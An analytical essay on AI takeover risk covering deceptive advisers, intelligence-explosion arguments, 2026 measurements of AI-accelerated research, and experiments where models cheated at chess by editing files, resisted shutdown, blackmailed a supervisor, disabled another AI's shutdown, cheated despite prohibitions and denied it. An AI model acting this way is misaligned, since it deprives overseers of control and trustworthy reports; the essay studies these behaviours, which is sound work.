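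Persuading an engineer to hand over a password is much harder than persuading someone to change a quiz answer. Participants in these studies had agreed to listen and had little to lose, whereas the engineer has training and colleagues, and could lose their job. But a machine that can talk to everyone doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees can grant it access and that each has a 1% chance of giving in, independently of the others. Then somebody almost certainly will. If access instead requires both members of a fixed pair to agree, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in, and the chance that any of the 500 pairs does so is about 5%. The machine is equally persuasive in both cases, but the risk is lower in the second because of how the company has arranged its permissions, which it can do before the machine talks to anyone.

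### Relying on a stronger adviser

Chess offers a partial test of the hope that people with AI advisers could compete with AI. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in a match where both could consult a computer. The computers cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without them.

In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their method of working with the programs. Barak and Edelman note that human-computer teams consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but they know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now be superfluous.

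That history partly supports Barak and Edelman, because it shows that weak players with strong tools are not outmatched. Someone who copies Stockfish's moves will usually draw against another copy of Stockfish, and most top games of correspondence chess, which allows computer help, now end in draws. But the person contributes little beyond the decision to play. In terms of Chin and colleagues' hierarchy of goals, people still control the aim but leave the moves to the engine.

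Outside chess, a person's contribution can even make the results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Companies will therefore have more reason to leave people out as machines improve.

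All this assumes that the adviser is honest. In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky, organised "Deception Chess" to test what happens when an adviser may be dishonest. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, with advice from three people who are better than both players. One adviser wants the weak player to win, while the other two want the weak player to lose but pretend otherwise. The weak player represents people who ask an advanced AI for help making AI safe and can't tell whether it is sincere.

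When most of the advisers are lying, the weak player can't rely on a vote among them and has to judge their arguments. If the player sees through a trap 95% of the time and the liars set ten traps in a game, the player will avoid all ten only about 60% of the time, and falling for one may be enough to lose. Volunteers have played too few games, under too many different conditions, to show how often liars succeed.

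GoteNoSente, who offered to take part, asked whether the advisers could use computers. With a computer, the liars could set much deeper traps, but the honest adviser could find convincing refutations. GoteNoSente wasn't sure which side would benefit more. The answer matters for control because it bears on whether people become safer or less safe when all their advisers improve together.

Barak and Edelman are hopeful on this point because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Students can learn quantum mechanics, which took many scientists and several scientific revolutions to discover. The computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a stronger example, since nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But a business strategy can't be checked this way. Barak and Edelman propose following only advice that an adviser can justify by its effect on something people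 understand, such as revenue or market share. People who keep to this rule will have to reject some good advice and may fall behind rivals who accept it.

### The "slightly unbeatable" opponent

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay posted in July 2026, argues that a machine could take control by making decisions only slightly better, and more consistently, than any combination of people who oppose it. The essay rejects much of the usual case for danger, treats self-improvement as an everyday matter, and considers today's language models fairly harmless, but it still concludes that building an advanced AI would almost certainly be fatal.

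The essay's argument rests partly on defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite obstacles and opposition. By this definition, anyone who builds something more intelligent than all of humanity has given up control. But proving theorems that no mathematician could prove would not by itself make a model intelligent in this sense. Someone still has to show that this more familiar kind of skill would give a model the power to overrule everyone.

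The essay argues this with the example of Dota 2, a computer game played between teams of five. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has a little over 2,000. By the essay's estimate, each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning an otherwise even game. Going from 2,000 to 14,000 takes eight such steps, so the odds become 3⁸, or 6,561, to one. The essay suggests the true odds are even higher, because experts make so few mistakes that an opponent could exploit.

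The calculation is correct, but 12,000 points is a large advantage, not a slight one. By the same rule, an extra 150 points would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. An edge that small matters little in a single contest and becomes decisive only over many, as with Scrabble programs. Outside games, the winner of each contest must also keep what it wins and use it in the next, while the losers fail to notice or can't change the terms.

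The machine must also have a goal that conflicts with what people want. Two copies of a very strong planner that both pursue their owner's goals aren't the owner's opponents. The essay replies that almost any goal would lead to human extinction and that every goal would lead to disempowerment, but it mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

The machine would also need access to things that people now hold. Kyre, in *Intelligence risk and distance to endgame*, makes much the same point as Hoel: Kyre would lose a normal game to Deep Blue, but would almost certainly win with a king and rook if Deep Blue had only a king. GoteNoSente argues similarly that America's National Security Agency, which has long been very good at hacking, couldn't take over the world even with all of the country's armed forces behind it, and that a slight advantage in security research would achieve much less.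 There might also be obstacles that no amount of intelligence can overcome. GoteNoSente suggests that a superintelligence a million years from now may still be unable to read a message that someone encrypts well today, though nobody has proved that the ciphers in use are unbreakable.

A commenter on Kyre's post answers with a different game. The board is 10,000 squares on each side, and the rules are too complicated for anyone to remember. A person starts with 80,000 pieces and Deep Blue with five. Five turns later, the person has 79,999 and Deep Blue has 13, because it uses moves that duplicate pieces. The person still feels safe. If Deep Blue's pieces keep increasing by about 21% a turn, they will reach 80,000 by about turn 51.

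This illustrates the danger better than an ordinary chess game does, because the machine starts weak and nobody has agreed to play by rules that both sides understand. For most of those 51 turns, the person could easily crush the smaller army and fails to only because they don't see the need. A lead in resources protects people if they notice that it is shrinking and act while they still have it.

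### Contests nobody has run

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tests in which the AI faced a fixed target, a willing listener or a forecasting question. To find out whether superior skill would be enough, researchers would need contests in which somebody resists the AI.

AISI could start by correcting the setup of Zero Energy and putting defenders on the network, some with the same models as the attackers and some without. If the attackers kept beating defenders who had equal tools, one of Barak and Edelman's main hopes, that people with AI can make important systems secure, would look much weaker. If the defenders usually held out, an AI would need to be well ahead of everyone else's for its lead in hacking to matter.

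Their comparison of two firms could also be run as a real experiment. Investors could give the same capital to a group of companies run by AI alone and to a group run by people with AI advisers, and compare the results after several years. Both groups would need many companies, because luck has a large effect on any single one. Varying the starting capital would show how big a lead people need, a figure missing from the arguments about handicaps. Adding a few dishonest advisers would show how quickly that lead disappears when people can't tell which advisers to trust. Even if the companies run by AI clearly won, the experiment wouldn't show whether AI would compete with people without being told to.

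## How fast a machine could outgrow its overseers

An experiment with companies run by AI would take years, and the AI would keep improving throughout. The pace of improvement matters because people need time to notice a fault, agree that it is one and correct it. Suppose this takes six months. If a machine's ability doubles every two years, it will be about 19% more capable by the time they correct the fault than when it appeared. If its ability doubles every month, it will be 64 times as capable, and a correction designed for the earlier version may no longer work.

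By the same calculation, a laboratory six months ahead of its competitors leads by 19% at the slower pace and by a factor of 64 at the faster one. Hanson's hope that AIs would hold one another to the law therefore looks much more plausible if growth is slow.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps. He argued that AI of at least human level will exist within centuries, that AI+, more intelligent than any person, will follow within decades, and that AI++, or superintelligence, will follow within decades of AI+. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban, stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build others.

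For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software. He also pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second step relies on methods that people can easily improve, which he calls extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same limitation, because a more exact copy isn't more intelligent. Machine learning is different, since engineers can usually improve a learning method soon after it works.

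The third step comes from Good and depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

After *n* such generations, ability has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. This is 97 when *n* is 48 and 107 when *n* is 49, so a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But suppose the gains halve each time, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. Ability then grows by a factor of

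1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and levels off about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so nobody could tell them apart from the first generation alone.

Gains that shrink more slowly can be almost as disappointing. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability grows without limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times its starting level.

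How long the process takes depends on the length of each generation as well as the number of generations. At one year each, 49 generations take 49 years, but a better machine may also work faster. Chalmers cites an argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff that if computing speed doubles in two years, and computers then take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but a milder speedup is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the first 10% gain takes a year and each later generation works 10% faster than the one before. After five and a half years the machines are only about twice as capable as at the start. After ten years they are eleven times as capable, and they reach the hundredfold gain after 10.9 years. Overseers who judged the process by its first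 half would be badly unprepared for its last year.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sorted the ways an explosion could fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle would prevent the growth from sustaining itself. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish, as in the halving series. Chalmers took diminishing returns most seriously, but thought small differences in design ability tend to have large effects. He suggested, for example, that Alan Turing could design a computer where an average person would design nothing of importance.

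A correlation obstacle arises when one ability explodes but the abilities people care about do not increase with it. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming without improving at diplomacy. Chalmers's argument does not require a general notion of intelligence, because it needs only one ability that improves itself and others that rise with it. The threat to human control then depends on which abilities rise. An explosion in programming skill would probably improve hacking ability too, but it is less clear how it would affect the ability to run a supply chain.

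Manifestation obstacles arise when the ability to build better machines exists but is not used. A disaster or an energy shortage could prevent its use, or people could decide not to continue. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely reason. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

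Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the complete sceptics among Chalmers's commentators, objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument already excludes this, because it counts a machine as the next generation only if it improves on its designer by at least a fixed amount. In the halving series, the second gain is 5% where the definition requires 10%, so there is no second generation. This answers the objection logically, but the proportionality thesis still needs defending, and Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument for it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis.

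McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed, but expected cleverer systems to find new methods when the old ones reached their limits. He added that even if intelligence did level off, making systems faster and more numerous could achieve much of what greater intelligence would. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

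A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences objected to Good's argument by applying it to teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could do the same in turn, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspected that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. AI differs because its designers can change the system that does the thinking, but the example still shows that an activity can be applied to itself without causing an explosion.

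*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists further doubts from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that nobody quite knows how to measure intelligence and that human level may not be a special threshold. Chalmers had partly anticipated the measurement problem. Steady 10% gains look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, not an explosion, so he required a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. His argument also doesn't need the process to start at human level.

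### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would pull ahead

In November 2008 Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why it should seem more plausible when a small team of AIs carries it out.

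Hanson's main evidence, in the exchange that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book, was the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start on such a useful technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

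Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong precedent and preferred the human brain. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't give its members better brains, so each improvement did too little to speed up the next. Fairly small changes separate the human brain from a chimpanzee's, and they gave one species control of the planet. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking might make a comparable jump within a single project. It could also take over poorly defended computers and keep its rivals off them.

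Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be small when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. But they disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to account for most of the progress. Hanson thought a capable mind consists largely of many separate pieces of knowledge, which firms can trade and copy.

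Hanson also thought growth could be fast. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) summarises his historical evidence that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Hanson thought a comparable jump could bring a doubling every month, or even every week. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if Hanson was right that no single firm would dominate such an economy, people could hardly supervise it and might still lose control.

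Hanson also remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. A reader added that an accelerating process would look unimpressive for most of that time, as in the calculation where half the period brings only a doubling.

They debated again in 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky again appealed to the step from chimpanzees to people. Hanson attributed much of humanity's success to culture, meaning that people can copy what others have discovered. Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards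 it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. (Many people had evidently stopped voting, so this is hardly a measure of persuasion.)

### What the 2013 paper added

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to replace the argument over precedents with the question of how much extra thinking an AI gets back for the thinking it puts into improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1.

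Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, and it could have grown about 16,000-fold by the time he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken 1.4 seconds. So people could control the reaction because of both the delay and the size of *k*. For AI, the comparable delays are the months it takes to train a model, build a chip factory or finish an experiment.

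Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain requires exponentially more work, so a million brilliant machines achieve only about twice as much as a thousand. Progress soon stalls.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up an economy in which no single system contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
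- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short delays).** One AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and improves a great deal before anyone has to build a new factory.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against the idea that an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He also argued that past economic growth understates what AI could do, because people have never been able to reinvest their profits in larger brains or faster neurons. The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, because the time natural selection took to make an improvement is a poor guide to how hard it would be for an engineer. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

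The paper didn't calculate *k* for AI. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which layer of uranium would start the reaction, but nobody understood thinking that well. Yudkowsky instead asked each side to write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out. He also stressed that a fast takeoff would not necessarily be bad, since the result would depend on the AI's goals. But an AI, unlike a heap of uranium, may find ways around whatever people use to slow it down.

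### How it would look from outside

Overseers would have to recognise an intelligence explosion to react to it in time. Hutter, an AI researcher who thought an explosion likely, distinguished two forms. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and people could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take up ever more matter and would soon compete with people for resources.

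Even the safe kind would quickly become unintelligible. People might record what the machines did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. At about 365,000 times human speed, an AI would do a thousand years of mental work in a day, and a person would need that long to read it at normal speed. The machines could slow down to talk to people, but would have to leave nearly everything out. Hutter added that efficient systems compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. He doubted that outsiders would by then associate what they saw with intelligence.

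Chalmers was somewhat more hopeful that outsiders would notice, since even an inward intelligence explosion would probably affect the world around it. But noticing an explosion is far from controlling it. To control it, people need warning while they can still follow the details, so they have to measure the early stages.

### Measurements of AI research in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that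 runs finished models for users. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents.

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day per researcher. This figure means less than it seems to, because it counts the hours that agents run, whether or not they discover anything. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, for the same reason, the earlier figure of 3.1 didn't mean research was three times as fast.

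The best evidence on the speed of research itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the rate without that help would be roughly 1.2 times the old one.

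The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Bot Mutiny's METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: the tests may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much research.

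If AI assistance doubles the speed of research but adds nothing further, progress continues steadily at the new rate. An explosion requires the resulting better models to raise the rate again, repeatedly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its own successors, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and says bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could make it wrong. The halving series gives weight to that caveat, because it also starts with a convincing gain.

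#### Insight and judgment

Yudkowsky expected machines to supply insights for their own successors, and there may be early signs of this. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text.

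These are impressions from people at one company, and they don't measure how valuable the insights were. The researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment, although one researcher had no confidence of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

Anthropic's agents are also taking on larger pieces of work. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's own index, which The Rundown AI also describes. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index relies partly on ratings Claude produced, which is a reason for caution, and it doesn't show that Claude chose which problems were worth working on.

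#### Bottlenecks that move

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, but only 30% of its computing power, EconoTimes reports. If agents can replace people more easily than they can replace computing power, the speed of research will increasingly depend on the experiments that need that power. This fits Hanson's view that progress depends on many different contributions.

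Suppose half the time in a research project goes into ideas and code, and half into running experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if the first half took no time, the experiments would limit the speed-up to 2. But if AI also chooses experiments well enough to halve the time spent running them, the project takes 30% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.3. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on whether agents acquire the research judgment that OpenAI's researchers still find lacking.

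The delay from checking results is harder to avoid. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model and had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Fourteen others needed revision. Computer-checked proofs can catch such errors in mathematics, but there may be no comparable test for a flaw in a new model's goals. Laboratories that check carefully will be slower than those that don't, so competition gives them a reason to check less, even though the delay protects people.

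OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, says that because of such bottlenecks, overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent activity. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

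#### How close the rivals are

There is less evidence on concentration, but it leans towards Hanson's view. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI took on much more of their research during 2026, so neither company is alone in using AI this way. Their measures are too different to show which company is ahead, or by how much.

Even a short lead could become more valuable as research speeds up. If ability doubles every month, a three-week lead would make a developer's AI about 60% more capable than its rival's. Hanson's list of factors included leaks of information, which he expected to keep competitors close together. But Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. If laboratories get better at keeping secrets, it becomes less safe to assume that their rivals will catch up.

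### What would settle it

A laboratory could test the proportionality thesis more directly than any of these measurements do by giving several matched teams the same computing power and the same few months to improve a small model. Some teams would use the newest agents, and others would use agents from six and twelve months earlier. Chalmers's thesis would hold over that range if each improvement in the agents produced an equal or larger improvement in the models they built, and it would fail if the improvements shrank, as in the halving series. Repeating the test with each new generation of agents would show whether returns were rising or falling before the total improvement became alarming.

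Testing Hanson's view against Yudkowsky's would instead require tracking the gap between the best and second-best laboratories, including their unreleased models, over several years. If the gap stayed small while research sped up several times over, Yudkowsky's single runaway project would look unlikely. A lead that grew as one laboratory's agents improved would count against Hanson's view. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would help if the companies measured the same things.

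People also need time to act on warnings. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research, and judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models to be low. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the models' mid-July date. If capability doubled every two years, it would grow little in that time, but if it doubled every month, the models would be about 16 times as capable by the time the review came out.

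Chalmers expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would be people's unwillingness to continue. Some of those best placed to continue now want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But the West Point objection still applies, because each laboratory or country may fear that its rivals will carry on. An agreement could ease that fear only if the parties could check on one another, and even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could not publish most of its best evidence.

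## What AI systems have done when a task conflicted with a limit

The time people have to correct a machine matters only if machines do things that need correcting. Participants in the early debate could not test whether they would, because no program of the time could understand a restriction and look for a way past it. Omohundro's chess robot, which had reason to resist being unplugged, was a thought experiment. Agents built on language models now constantly encounter restrictions, and researchers can count how often they comply.

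### A chess game with the computer in reach

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told seven language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. None was good enough to win fairly, but they could change files on the computer that ran the game. The researchers could read the scratchpad each model used to work out its next move.

TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat at chess in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. The cheating by o1-preview succeeded in 6% of its trials. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the stored position so that its opponent resigned.

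The other five models did not cheat unprompted. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI's o1 never tried, although it was newer and more powerful than o1-preview, and Palisade suspected that OpenAI had tightened its guardrails. But Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, cites a revised version of the study in which OpenAI's later o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The rate therefore went from about a third for o1-preview to zero for o1, then to almost nine in ten for o3. Greater ability alone doesn't explain that pattern, and differences in training probably account for much of it.

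Broersen objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. That is not very reassuring here, because these models could also search through actions on a computer.

The study supports Omohundro only in part. The models found an unwelcome means to an assigned goal, as his robot would, but they didn't resist anyone or try to keep themselves running. They were told to win and were not told to leave the files alone, so they may have misjudged what they were being asked to do.

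### Orders to shut down

Palisade's next experiment more closely resembled the case of the robot and its plug. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

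Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade varied the wording of the instructions and their place in the prompt, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Palisade concluded that unclear instructions could not fully explain the resistance.

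The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, thought unclear instructions explained most of it. The model had two orders from the same user, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and nobody had said which came first. The team rebuilt the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

- With no advance warning, the model went straight to the shutdown 7% of the time. This is a strict measure, which counts even an attempt to hand in the answers early as a failure to comply.
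- When the instructions said that a shutdown notice might appear and that the model must comply, it did so 84% of the time.
- When they also said that shutdown took priority over the problems, and explained how to comply, it did so every time.
- It still complied every time when the team added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped.

The clear instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model in 500 runs each. In another version, the notice arrived only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time.

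These results count strongly against a fixed urge to survive, which should have shown up most when the model faced being wiped. They don't prove that resistance is impossible, because even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. The team also didn't claim that its wording would work in other settings.

The results weaken Omohundro's argument less than they seem to. The models stopped resisting once they had finished their task, as his chess robot would if it cared only about the current game. While problems remained, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the need to finish them or save its progress, which is the kind of reasoning Omohundro described. Ambiguity in the instructions explains why the model put the task above the shutdown order, but it doesn't account for the model's reasoning that shutdown would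 interfere with the task.

But a goal that a user assigns for an afternoon and can overrule with a sentence is very different in practice from a goal that a system brings to everything it does. Thorstad compares a system with the first kind of goal to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. People can live with an agent that would prefer to carry on, as long as telling it to stop changes what it prefers to do.

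### Resistance with no task to finish

The results of some experiments are harder to explain by conflicting orders. In 2025 Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to a fictional company's emails. They showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a variation with multiple models, Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail.

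Being replaced by a system with the same aims doesn't put those aims at risk, so an agent that reasoned as Omohundro expected would have had little reason to resist. Anthropic has since traced the behaviour to online writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer do it. If that explanation is right, the models were partly acting out a familiar story. (Some of them also distrusted what the emails said about the replacement, so bad reasoning may have played a part.)

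Models have also protected other models. Fortune (2026) describes experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism after positive interactions with it. The prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts left out such language.

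An AI agent that only pursued its own goal would have no obvious reason to save another agent that didn't help with that goal. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect their families and even strangers. Whatever the reason, an operator who can't shut down a faulty agent because another agent has intervened has lost some control.

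### Cheating after a clear prohibition

Models sometimes cheat even when plainly told not to, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the whole problem. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, each run under three sets of instructions. Without a prohibition, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. Under the strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated 8.5% of the time. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more often with a prohibition than without one.

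About three quarters of the cheating therefore disappeared. Misunderstanding explains at most that share, because the strictest instructions also threatened a penalty, which could deter a system trying to pass even if it had understood the rule all along. The 8.5% that remained is harder to explain as misunderstanding.

In July 2026 Britain's AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A denial suggests that the model knew it had broken a rule, though models can also be wrong about what they have just done.

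Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

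Copying an accepted cheat could be a reasonable guess about the rules, since its acceptance suggests that the people in charge don't mind. Copying a rejected cheat looks much more like a habit, because the rejection suggests that they do. Vaid's results also undermine the common assumption that using more agents is safer. If each of ten agents had an independent 5% chance of cheating, all ten would almost never cheat together, but agents that copy one another can all cheat at once.

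#### How much models differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

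*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the best-scoring models mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

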